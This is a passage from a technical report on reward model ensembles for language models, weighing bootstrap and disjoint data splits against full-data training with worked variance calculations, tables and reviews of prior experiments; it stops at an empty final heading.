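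The developer should again resample prompts when calculating error bars on the test results. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) explains that resampling correlated rows one by one makes confidence intervals too narrow. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that it is practical to keep each prompt's responses together throughout. They trained reward models on complete groups of four responses from 5,239 prompts, tested them on 1,123 other prompts, and resampled both prompts and training seeds for their confidence intervals.

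### Splitting by annotator or source

When the data is split by annotator, disagreement between ensemble members can reflect differences between people rather than a lack of data. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. With enough data, members trained on random sets of prompts should still agree with each other. But if each member learns from one group of like-minded annotators, some should favour A and others B, and collecting more comparisons from the same groups would not make them agree.

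Some researchers want this second kind of disagreement. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose that the share of members preferring a response should match the share of annotators who prefer it, so three of five members should favour A in this example. But they argue against dividing annotators into groups, because people's preferences change with context, annotators with identical recorded traits can still disagree sharply, and small groups may supply too little data. They instead train each new member to correct the ensemble's remaining mismatch with the annotators' shares, which does not require knowing who gave which label.

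Whether to split by annotator depends on the purpose, as two experiments with simulated robots show. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fitted a separate reward model for each of up to 100 simulated users, who wanted the robot to move at different speeds or in different styles. An average of these models might satisfy few users. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, also simulated 100 annotators but pooled their labels to train one ensemble. Pooling made sense because the annotators all judged by the same true reward and differed only in their errors, such as being short-sighted or picking the wrong response up to 20% of the time.

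Real annotators can differ in both ways. The InstructGPT researchers divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the omitted group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The small gap suggests that these annotators mostly wanted the same things, but they had passed a screening test and worked from shared instructions, so a broader population might show a larger gap.

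Even a random division of annotators can cause lasting disagreement between ensemble members. If 40 annotators are split evenly into five groups, each member learns the average preferences of eight people. More comparisons from the same eight people would make the estimate of that average more precise, but only adding annotators to each group would bring the groups' averages closer together. A developer who wants disagreement to indicate missing data should therefore train every member on comparisons from every annotator, in similar proportions.

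Sometimes the developer does want to know how the reward would change with different annotators. If several annotators judge each prompt, Owen and Eckles's method draws a random weight for each prompt and each annotator, then weights each comparison by the product of the two. With double-or-nothing weights, which are 0 or 2 with equal probability, a comparison gets weight 4 with probability 1/4 and weight 0 otherwise, so each member trains on only a quarter of the data. No resampling method gives exactly the right variance for data grouped by both prompt and annotator, but for an average, this method overstates it by at most a factor of three.

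Splitting by data source mixes even more causes of disagreement, since sources can differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the people who labelled them. To measure the combined effect, the developer can train a second ensemble on random parts of the same sizes, each containing prompts from all sources, and compare how much the two ensembles disagree on a common test set. Any extra disagreement in the ensemble split by source comes from differences between the sources, though the comparison can't separate differences in taste from differences in subject matter.

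## What bootstrap ensembles in deep reinforcement learning showed

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning tried bootstrap ensembles of neural networks before reward model ensembles became common for language models. Bootstrapped DQN (2016), one of the two best-known systems, ended up giving every ensemble member all the data. The other, from Christiano and colleagues (2017), trained each reward model on its own resample.

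### Ten heads on one network

DQN learns to play Atari games using a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and explores by sometimes choosing at random, but random moves rarely form a long plan. Osband and colleagues wanted an agent that would pursue an uncertain option for many steps, so they needed several value estimates that differ where the agent has little experience.

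Bootstrapped DQN has one set of convolutional layers, which process the screen image, and ten heads that each estimate the value of every action. At the start of each episode (one play of the game), the agent picks a head at random and takes the actions with the highest values under that head until the episode ends. The system stores each step in a replay buffer, which holds the last million steps, along with ten flags that record which heads may train on that step. It regularly draws 32 stored steps at random and uses each one to update the heads whose flags are 1. The heads' gradients also update the shared layers, but these gradients are first divided by ten so that the layers don't change too fast.

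Each flag is 1 with probability p. Setting p to 0.5 gives the double-or-nothing bootstrap, and setting it to 1 gives every head all the data. Successive steps of a game are closely related, like comparisons that share a prompt. In the Atari experiments, the researchers drew one flag per head for each whole episode.

Across 49 games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than DQN, although its best scores were roughly similar. Every value of p that Osband and colleagues tried performed about equally well and beat DQN, a result they called strange. They chose p = 1 to save computation, because with p = 0.5 each head can use only half of every shared batch and training needs about twice as many iterations. With p = 1, every head trains on all the data, so the system that played the 49 games did no resampling. Separately trained reward models don't need the extra iterations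 because they can skip the comparisons with weight 0.

### Why the heads differed without resampling

Osband and colleagues suggested four reasons why the heads stayed different while sharing all their data:

- Each head learns from its own target values.
- Atari is deterministic, so a stored step is never a noisy measurement.
- The heads are deep networks with different random starting values, so they probably generalize differently.
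- The agent's behaviour changes slowly, so even with p = 0.5 the heads would probably train on nearly identical data.

They did not test these reasons separately, and they called for more research on when sharing data matters.

In another experiment, they generated 20 noisy points from a wavy curve, with none in part of the input range, and trained small networks on 50 bootstrap samples of them. They report that resampling was necessary here to get meaningful uncertainty estimates. Training a reward model is more like this task than like training an Atari agent, because a reward model also learns from a fixed set of noisy labels.

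*Shared Learning* (Menon and Ravindran, 2017) describes Bootstrapped DQN as having shown that different training samples matter less than independent initialization. But Osband and colleagues always started the heads from different random values when they varied p, so they did not compare the two. They also varied p only in deterministic environments: Atari and a simple chain of states. They tested the agent on a chain where half of its moves to the right failed at random, but did not report how p affected the result there.

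### Do the same reasons apply to reward models?

Reward models have nothing like the separate target values. When head k trains on a step, its target is, in simplified form,

y_k = r + γ max_a Q_k(s′, a),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less, and Q_k is an older copy of the same head. Suppose r is 0, and one head values the next state at 5 while another values it at 8. Their targets are then 4.95 and 7.92, so training on the same step preserves most of their disagreement. In a reward model ensemble, every member that trains on a comparison gets the same label, which pulls their predictions together. Osband and colleagues themselves contrast their heads with supervised learning, where all the networks fit the same data.

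Preference labels are also far from deterministic. Suppose a dataset contains ten comparisons of one kind, and annotators preferred the shorter response in six of them. Members that train on all ten will tend to learn the same 60% preference. With double-or-nothing weights, the share in each member's training data has a standard deviation of about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.15, so it might be 45% for one member and 75% for another. This spread reflects the uncertainty that remains after only ten noisy labels. In a deterministic game, ten records of the same action in the same state would all show the same outcome, so resampling them would change nothing.

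Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of label noise in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*. Their ensembles used random starting values and prior functions, which are fixed random networks added to the members' outputs to keep them different where data are scarce. On synthetic classification tasks, adding double-or-nothing weights made little difference when the researchers tuned the settings for each task. They then flipped 25% of the training labels in one class, so that some inputs had noisier labels than others. With this uneven noise, the weights improved the ensemble's joint predictions but not its predictions for single inputs.

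A joint prediction gives the probability of several labels together, which depends on how the members disagree. If two members each give two labels a 0.5 probability of being 1, the ensemble gives a probability of 0.25 that both labels are 1. If one member predicts 0.9 for both labels and the other predicts 0.1, the average for each label is still 0.5, but the probability that both are 1 rises to 0.41. The joint prediction can therefore distinguish members that agree a label is unpredictable from members that have learned different things.

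The researchers found a similar pattern with ensembles of ten image classifiers. When they mislabeled 25% of the images in half the classes, random weights that kept 75% or 90% of the images for each member clearly improved the joint predictions. With clean labels, resampling brought no advantage over well-tuned prior functions, and double-or-nothing weights did poorly. The researchers suspected that ten members were too few and that the labels had too little noise for resampling to help.

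Noise in preference data also varies between comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when people judged a comparison again, they repeated their choice 59% of the time if their first preference was slight and 74% of the time otherwise. Resampling therefore probably helps reward models more than it helps Atari agents. But the benefit may differ in size from the one Dwaracherla and colleagues found, because their networks did not share a pretrained backbone.

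Random initialization probably creates less diversity among reward models than it did among the heads of Bootstrapped DQN. Judging by the layer sizes, each of those heads has about 1.6 million parameters and the shared layers have only about 78,000, so roughly 95% of the parameters behind each head's estimates are randomly initialized for that head alone. For a reward head with 2,049 parameters on a backbone of 1.7 billion, the proportion is about one in a million.

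In the extreme case, random initialization contributes nothing. If a developer trains only the reward heads on a fixed backbone and penalizes large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so fully trained members would be identical whatever their seeds. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove the equivalent result for linear regression, where members that differ only by seed make identical predictions. Fine-tuning the backbone makes it easier for different seeds to produce different models.

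Preference data can overlap much as replay data does. If an Atari agent keeps playing in a similar way, removing some episodes from a head's data leaves many like them. Likewise, drawing a separate weight for each comparison can leave every ensemble member with data on almost every prompt. Resampling whole prompts is a better test, because finding no benefit from resampling single comparisons may show only that the members' data were too similar.

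Bootstrapped DQN is good evidence that an ensemble doesn't need resampling when its members have large, separately initialized parts, learn from their own targets and see little noise. A typical reward model ensemble meets none of these conditions, so the choice of p = 1 is weak support for training every reward model on all the data. The regression task shows that resampling can be necessary with noisy labels, but it used 20 data points and small networks without pretraining, so it doesn't establish that resampling would help reward models.

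Disagreement also serves a different purpose in each kind of ensemble. Bootstrapped DQN can explore if just one head overrates an untried action, because the agent will then try it and the new data will correct the estimate. A reward model ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset gets no such correction, and its developer needs the disagreement to be larger where the reward scores are wrong. Similar game scores for every value of p do not show whether p affected how well disagreement matched error.

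### The resampled reward models of 2017

Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models on bootstrap samples, each a small network without a pretrained backbone. For each model, they held out a fraction 1/e of the data for validation, presumably its out-of-bag data. With 700 comparisons, each model would then train on about 442 distinct comparisons and validate on the other 258.

Christiano and colleagues used the validation sets to help control overfitting, adjusting the penalty on large weights to keep each member's validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times its training loss. A developer who copies this method but trains every member on all the data needs a separate set of comparisons for validation.

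Normalizing each member's rewards before averaging stopped a member whose scores happened to vary ten times as much as the others' from dominating the average. But normalization also removes any real difference in how strongly the members' scores separate good behaviour from bad.

To choose which clips to show people, they sampled ten times as many pairs as they needed. Each member predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and they sent annotators the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would therefore rank above a pair with three predictions of 0.5, even though the averages are equal. Using predicted preferences also avoids the problem of arbitrary zero points.

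Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time to see what mattered. They averaged results over five runs with 700 labels for the simulated robots and three runs with 5,500 labels for Atari. One variant chose clips at random instead of by disagreement. Another replaced the ensemble with a single reward model, and it also had to use random clips because a single model provides no disagreement. The effect of the ensemble alone is therefore the difference in performance between these two variants, not between the single model and the full system.

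The results appear as learning curves without summary numbers. The only stated conclusion about either variant is that choosing clips by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. No experiment tested three reward models all trained on the same data, so the results cannot show whether resampling helped. The labels in these tests also came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so they contained no noise and resampling could help less than it would with human annotators.

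Another variant shows a limit of averaging an ensemble. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the agents learned strange behaviour. In Pong, for example, an agent sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Only the timing of the labels changed, so the agent was presumably still following the average of three resampled reward models. Those models had learned only part of the true reward, and averaging them could not supply the rest.

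### Later preference-based agents

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) developed the next version of the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, training agents on nine games with both human demonstrations and preferences. They used a single reward model instead of an ensemble and chose clips at random. They report that uncertainty estimates from Christiano and colleagues' type of ensemble were no better than random choice for selecting clips and slowed down the reward model's updates.

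*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for training simulated robots with fewer human labels, again uses an ensemble. It has three reward models "to improve the stability in reward learning" and limits each model's output to a fixed range. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based agents, uses the same design. Both papers describe training each model with the same loss and neither mentions resampling, so the models, as described, differ only by random seed.

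The PEBBLE experiments again gave mixed results for choosing clips by disagreement. It worked better than random choice for a four-legged robot, but not for two simpler simulated robots. On robot-arm tasks, choosing uncertain pairs generally helped, but made little difference on the easier tasks. PEBBLE's default is to choose the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 0.5, which does not require an ensemble. In the B-Pref tests on the four-legged robot, this method and disagreement both beat random choice. A benefit from asking about uncertain pairs therefore doesn't show that the ensemble members disagreed in a useful way.

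B-Pref also includes simulated annotators who make errors. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, regardless of which clips it sees. Another follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs most often when two clips are almost equally good. Agents trained with either annotator often performed poorly. The second annotator produces the kind of uneven noise that made resampling useful in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, so it is a natural test for resampled reward models. But the B-Pref experiments did not compare resampled members with members that shared all their data.

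## How much accuracy each member loses by seeing less data

An ensemble member trained on fewer comparisons usually predicts preferences less accurately. A learning curve, which plots a model's accuracy or loss against the amount of training data, shows how much performance drops. Averaging the members' scores can recover part of this drop by cancelling some of their separate errors.

### The cost of halving the data

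Reward models improve more slowly as data accumulate. Going from 5,000 comparisons to 10,000 helps about as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000, so lost data is convenient to measure in halvings. *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported that doubling the number of comparisons raised reward models' validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

*WorldPM* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, reports much longer learning curves, for preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on about 15 million examples from public forums. Test loss followed a power law, so each halving of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor.

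In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured reward instead of accuracy. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. For each small model, they recorded the largest gain in gold reward that best-of-n sampling achieved at any n up to 8,192. With M comparisons, the gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest model, this curve had an R² of 0.992. A plain logarithm, under which each halving of the data reduces the gain by the same amount, fit almost as well at 0.990, and slightly better than the first curve when the labels were noisy. A curve proportional to √M reached only 0.803.

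Two details of this experiment limit what it can show about splitting. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons covered only about 33 prompts. The models also made a single pass through the data with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the accuracy lost with smaller datasets may therefore be due to shorter training.

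Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, avoided the second problem when they compared ways of selecting preference data. They repeated the selected comparisons to match the original dataset's size, so every reward model trained for the same number of steps. They also found that which comparisons a model sees can matter more than how many. On expert-level prompts, 45,000 human labels gave a lower test loss than either 110,000 labels from the language model Gemini 3 Flash or both sets combined. A random split cannot produce this benefit, because it removes good and bad comparisons in equal proportion.

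### The cost of each scheme

Training a member on a fraction f of the distinct comparisons amounts to halving its data log₂(1/f) times. The table starts from 10,000 comparisons and uses Stiennon and colleagues' figure of 1.1 points of accuracy lost per halving. The last column uses the curve from Aouad and colleagues to give the lost reward as a share of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

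| Scheme | Distinct comparisons | Halvings lost | Accuracy lost (points) | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% subsample | 9,000 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Bootstrap | 6,320 | 0.66 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Double-or-nothing | 5,000 | 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Five-way disjoint split | 2,000 | 2.32 | 2.6 | 27% |

If a reward model trained on everything is 72% accurate, each member of the disjoint split would be about 69.4% accurate. But the estimated loss of 1.1 points per halving of the data comes from one summarization dataset, so a developer should measure the loss again by training on all, half and a quarter of the comparisons. The test set has to be large, because with 1,000 test comparisons, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the expected loss from a halving. Testing all the models on the same comparisons and averaging over several seeds makes the difference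 easier to detect.

The estimate of 0.66 halvings for the bootstrap may be too low, because the repeats in a bootstrap sample add no new information and give some comparisons more weight than others. For an ordinary average of n items with variance s², this uneven weighting raises a member's total error variance to 2s²/n, exactly what one full halving of the data would give. Double-or-nothing and exponential weights have the same effect on an average, even though exponential weights keep every comparison.

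Better labels can offset some of the loss. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to train reward models on the strength of each preference as well as its direction. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, its best version matched the final score of ordinary Bradley–Terry training with about 30% fewer comparisons. That is close to the 37% of comparisons that a bootstrap member never sees, though a full-data ensemble could also improve by using the same method.

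### What averaging recovers

Suppose J members predict a quantity whose true value is y. Let f_k be member k's prediction and f̄ the average prediction. For a reward model, the quantity should be the difference between two responses' scores, since single scores have an arbitrary zero point. Then

(f̄ − y)² = (1/J) Σ_k (f_k − y)² − (1/J) Σ_k (f_k − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which is their average squared deviation from the ensemble mean f̄. Statisticians call this the ambiguity decomposition. It follows from writing member k's error, f_k − y, as (f_k − f̄) + (f̄ − y), then squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from f̄ add up to zero.

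For example, suppose the true difference is 1 and five members predict 0.4, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8. Their average squared error is 0.28 and their spread is 0.24. The average prediction, 1.2, has a squared error of 0.04, which equals the average squared error minus the spread. Splitting the data tends to raise both the members' errors and their spread, so it improves the combined prediction only if the spread grows by more than the average squared error.

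The decomposition is exact for squared error but not for accuracy. The Bradley–Terry loss has a weaker guarantee that the loss of the average score difference is never higher than the members' average loss, because −log σ(z) is convex. This guarantee compares the ensemble only with its own members, so an ensemble of weakened members can still do worse than one model trained on all the data.

How much the average gains depends on how similar the members' errors are. If each member's error has mean zero and variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

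variance of the average error = v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

This is Afrin and Shihab's formula in another form, with a shared variance of ρv and a separate variance of (1 − ρ)v. With v = 1 and five members, the variance of their average error is 0.2 if the errors are independent, 0.6 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical.

The next table applies the formula to members that each compute a simple average from 10,000 items. All variances are in multiples of s²/10,000, the error variance of the full-data average.

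| Scheme | One member's error variance | Correlation between members | Error variance of five members' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% subsamples | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Bootstrap, double-or-nothing or exponential weights | 2 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| Five-way disjoint split | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The disjoint split reduces each member's accuracy the most, but the combined estimate is as accurate as one from the full data, because the average of five averages, each over 2,000 different items, is the average of all 10,000. The combined bootstrap estimate is less accurate because, even after five draws, some items have counted more often than others. With J members, its error variance is 1 + 1/J times the full-data value, so it approaches that value only as the developer adds members. Linear regression behaves in nearly the same way, provided that each part contains many more items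 than the model has features.

### Why neural networks recover less

Averaging cancels errors that differ between members, but a small dataset can bias every member's estimates in the same direction. Suppose training pulls each estimate towards zero as strongly as 500 imaginary comparisons that show no preference. A model with 10,000 real comparisons then learns about 95% of the true score difference (10,000/10,500). A member with 2,000 learns 80% (2,000/2,500), and averaging five such members still gives 80%.

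Training on less data would not change the ranking of responses if it shrank every score difference by the same proportion, but a network needs more data to learn rare patterns than common ones. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 comparisons depend on whether a response invents a citation. A full-data model may learn from them to penalize invented citations. In a five-way disjoint split, each member sees about 20 of them and may learn only that annotators like longer answers. Averaging the members' scores does not help if all five miss the pattern.

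A vote among members has the same limit. If five members were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) describes such independence as idealized and unrealistic. Members trained on disjoint data still share some errors.

### Experiments that compared resampling with full data

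The usual argument for giving every member all the data comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They reason that bootstrap resampling is useful when training has a single best solution, since the members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks can settle on many different solutions, so random starting values and data order already make the members differ, and resampling mainly reduces the data each one sees. The paper reports that resampling worsened performance in its experiments, but gives no figures for this.

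In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) trained ensembles of four or five image classifiers in three ways: with different random starting weights and all the data, with the same starting weights and bootstrap samples, and with both different starting weights and bootstrap samples. The table shows the percentage of images that each ensemble classified correctly using its members' average prediction.

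| Dataset and network | One network | Different starts, all data | Bootstrap, same start | Bootstrap, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Quick | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR100, NiN | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet type | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, NiN | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

When the networks already had different starting weights, resampling removed between half and four-fifths of the ensemble's advantage over a single network. To find out why, Lee and colleagues repeated the CIFAR10 experiment with 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the dataset. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so they concluded that most of the loss came from missing images rather than repeated ones.

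The comparison applies only partly to reward models, which usually start from one backbone, so a developer cannot get the fully different starting weights that produced the best results in the table. The closest match is the column for bootstrap samples with the same starting weights, where three of the four ensembles beat a single network. The experiment did not include the right baseline for that column, which would be an ensemble whose members share starting weights, train on all the data, and differ only in data order.

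In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of unique items and still found that bootstrap ensembles of deep networks had no benefit over simpler baselines. This suggests that missing items are not the whole problem. The result is compatible with the CIFAR10 control, because losing distinct images can explain why bootstrap ensembles do worse, while the variety that resampling adds may still be too small to make them do better. Nixon and colleagues also question whether randomizing the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

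Larger ensembles show the same pattern. Hauptvogel and Igel compared bootstrap and full-data ensembles in seven combinations of network and dataset, covering film reviews, everyday images and retinal scans. The bootstrap ensembles were less accurate than the full-data ensembles in all seven, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. They still beat a single full-data network in five of the seven, and fell behind it by only 0.1 or 0.2 points in the other two. Averaging therefore made up for most or all of the accuracy that the members lost by seeing less data.

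The smallest gap, 0.3 points, was on the film reviews, the only text task. It may understate how much accuracy resampling loses. The full-data networks trained on 20,000 of the 25,000 reviews, and the rest were used to decide when to stop training. The bootstrap networks could use their out-of-bag reviews for this instead. If the bootstrap drew from all 25,000, each of its networks saw about 15,800 distinct reviews, only about 21% fewer than the full-data networks. Using out-of-bag data this way also means that bootstrapping reward models loses somewhat less accuracy than it first appears to.

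The loss can be large when models predict numbers instead of categories. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compares full-data ensembles with ordinary bootstrapped ones on eight simulated regression problems, with 100 simulations of each. The bootstrapped ensembles had higher typical error on all eight, by 3% to 38%. The paper's proposed method avoids this loss by making predictions with the full-data ensemble and using the bootstrap only to estimate uncertainty. A reward model developer could do the same by taking the score from full-data members and the disagreement from resampled ones, but this would require training more models.

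Model size also matters. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* covers nearly 600 ensembles of neural network classifiers and a range of methods that sacrifice some of the members' accuracy for more varied predictions. These methods could improve ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Reward models are large, which counts against splitting the data if the goal is a more accurate average score.

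Another reason to build an ensemble, besides a more accurate average, is that disagreement between its members can help identify errors. The joint predictions in the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues showed that resampling can make this disagreement more informative without improving the average prediction. A developer could reasonably accept a slightly worse average in return for disagreement that marks errors more reliably, and the accuracy results measure only the loss in that trade.

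### Full data in reward model ensembles

Coste and colleagues gave every reward model all 46,000 prompts in their dataset, each with one comparison. They argue against smaller training sets by citing Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, rather than an experiment with split preference data. The cited work used neither preference comparisons nor a shared pretrained backbone. A pretrained backbone could reduce the accuracy lost to splitting, because the model has learned much of what the task requires before it trains on any comparisons. Full-data members with a common backbone also vary less, so averaging them may help less than it did for Lee and colleagues' image classifiers.

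Coste and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, using reward models with 44 million parameters trained on noisy labels. More data improved the final policy, and ensembles improved it further. But all members saw the same comparisons at each size, so the results don't show how much data a developer should give up for additional members, or the reverse.

In their test of ensemble size, performance improved noticeably between three members and four, but in most cases hardly changed between four and five. When every member trains on the full data, an unnecessary fifth member wastes only compute. In a disjoint split, it also reduces every other member's share of the comparisons from 25% to 20%. That is 0.32 of a halving, which would lower accuracy by about 0.35 points at Stiennon and colleagues' rate. A developer who chooses a disjoint split therefore has a stronger reason to keep the ensemble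 small.

### A shared first stage

The developer can reduce the accuracy lost to splitting by training one shared model on some of the data before training the members separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, built three-member ensembles in two stages. They first fine-tuned a single 7-billion-parameter backbone with three reward heads on a dataset of noisy preferences. They then gave each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights, and trained the adapters and heads on a second dataset of human preferences.

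Without the first stage, the adapters performed poorly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a backbone that had never learned to predict rewards. With it, the ensemble matched three fully separate reward models in best-of-n sampling while using far less memory. After reinforcement learning, policies trained with the adapter ensemble averaged 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 4.20 for an ensemble whose members differed only in their heads. Each average has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the difference may be due to chance. All three members trained on the same human preferences in the second stage, so the experiment did not test splitting.

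Adding a disjoint split to this design would be easy. With 10,000 comparisons, the developer could train the shared stage on 5,000 and divide the rest into five parts of 1,000. Each member would then learn from 6,000 distinct comparisons and lose 0.74 halvings instead of 2.32. The bootstrap gives each member slightly more data, 6,320 distinct comparisons, with less overlap between members. The two-stage ensemble mainly saves compute, since it processes 10,000 comparisons in total, while the bootstrap ensemble processes about 31,600, even when it uses weights in place of copies.

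If each member computes a simple average, weighting its 6,000 items equally, each item from the shared stage counts five times as much in the ensemble's average as an item from one of the separate parts. The average of the five members then has 1.44 times the error variance of the full-data average, compared with 1.2 times for the bootstrap. The variance among members is only 0.28 times the sampling variance, whereas for the bootstrap the two are equal, so this ensemble is less accurate and less varied than the bootstrap ensemble.

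Using separate data for the first stage, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids using up half of the main dataset. A general preference model can serve the same purpose. *WorldPM* reports that starting from its forum-trained models improved generalization after fine-tuning on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The smallest of these is about the size of one part in a five-way split of 35,000 comparisons, so members with a good starting point might lose less accuracy under a disjoint split. But every member would inherit any errors the model learned from forum users' votes.

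## How much disagreement splitting adds when members share a pretrained model

Starting from the same pretrained model also makes the members more alike. How much disagreement a split adds depends largely on whether training changes the backbone or only the reward heads.

### Linear heads on a frozen backbone

Some developers freeze the backbone, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train only a linear reward head. The backbone then turns every response into a fixed list of numbers, its features. Let d_i be the features of the preferred response in comparison i minus those of the other response, θ the head's coefficients, one for each feature, and λ the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. Member k minimizes

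L_k(θ) = Σ_i w_ik × [−log σ(θ · d_i)] + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖².

Each term in the sum is convex and the penalty curves upwards in every direction, so this loss has a single minimum. Fully trained members that share all their data therefore end up identical.

Resampling the data moves the minimum of the loss. Suppose one feature records whether a response cites a source, and in 100 comparisons the two responses differ only in this feature. If annotators preferred the response with the citation in 70 of them, the feature's coefficient is ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, ignoring the small penalty. Across bootstrap members, the coefficient would have a standard deviation of about 0.22. With ten such comparisons and the same 70% preference, the standard deviation would be about 0.69. Members that differed only by seed would all have the same coefficient in either case.

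A developer with a linear head can get this information without an ensemble. *RewardUQ* describes a Bayesian linear head, which estimates the uncertainty of a score difference from the shape of the loss around its minimum. For two responses whose features differ by d, the standard deviation is

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + λI.

Here p_i is the predicted probability of the recorded preference and I is the identity matrix. In the citation example, the formula gives the same 0.22 from a single trained head. The *RewardUQ* experiments used a version without the p_i(1 − p_i) weights, which takes less compute. This version got the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, although an ensemble of small neural-network heads beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

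The formula and the bootstrap give different uncertainties for the coefficient of a feature that never differs within a training comparison. The formula gives a standard deviation of 1/√λ, the same as before training. In the bootstrap, no resample contains any evidence about the coefficient, so the penalty pulls it to zero in every member and the members agree exactly. Disagreement from resampling therefore doesn't show that the data lacks evidence about such a feature.

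Frozen-backbone heads trained on the same data can still give very different scores. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten linear heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. On four sets of test prompts, the variance of the heads' scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14. Arbitrary zero points may explain part of this, and incomplete training is another possible cause. Gradient descent changes the coefficients slowly in directions where the training comparisons contain little information, so much of each head's random starting value can survive there. A developer can check this by continuing training and measuring the variance of score differences between responses. If that variance keeps shrinking, the random starting values matter only because training stopped early.

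### Tying each head to its own starting point

The developer can also preserve the effect of the random starting values on purpose. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe a system that uses reward uncertainty to choose which pairs of responses to send for labelling. Its ensemble consists of small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone, and all of them train on the same comparisons. The loss for head k includes the term

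ζ × ‖φ_k − φ̃_k‖²,

where φ_k stands for the head's current parameters, φ̃_k for its random starting values, and ζ for the strength of the tie. Each head is anchored to a different point, so the heads remain different where the data have little to say. A second term keeps scores near zero, as in *RewardUQ*.

Anchoring doesn't reduce the training data, but it represents a different kind of uncertainty from resampling. In a simple case from Dwaracherla and colleagues' linear theory, an ensemble estimates one coefficient, which has a variance of 1 before any data arrive, from measurements with a noise variance of 4. Each member can start from a random anchor, add fresh random noise to its labels, or do both. The added noise plays the same role as resampling. With suitable settings, the variances among members are as follows.

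| Measurements | From anchors alone | From noisy labels alone | From both | Correct uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without data, all the disagreement comes from the anchors. After 36 noisy measurements, the anchors have almost no effect, and the variance of an ensemble that relied on them alone would be a tenth of the correct value. Preference labels are also noisy, so anchored heads can agree too closely on subjects that the dataset covers only moderately well. Combining anchors with resampling maintains disagreement both where there is no data and where coverage is moderate, but each member then trains on less data.

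The developer also has to choose the anchor's strength, ζ, which directly affects how much the members disagree. Melikidze and colleagues reduce ζ exponentially as their system collects more comparisons, because they consider the anchor most important early in training. If ζ fell to zero, linear heads with the same penalty on large coefficients would eventually coincide. The heads in their system have hidden layers, so the loss can have several minima and different seeds can still lead to different results.

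### Fine-tuning the backbone

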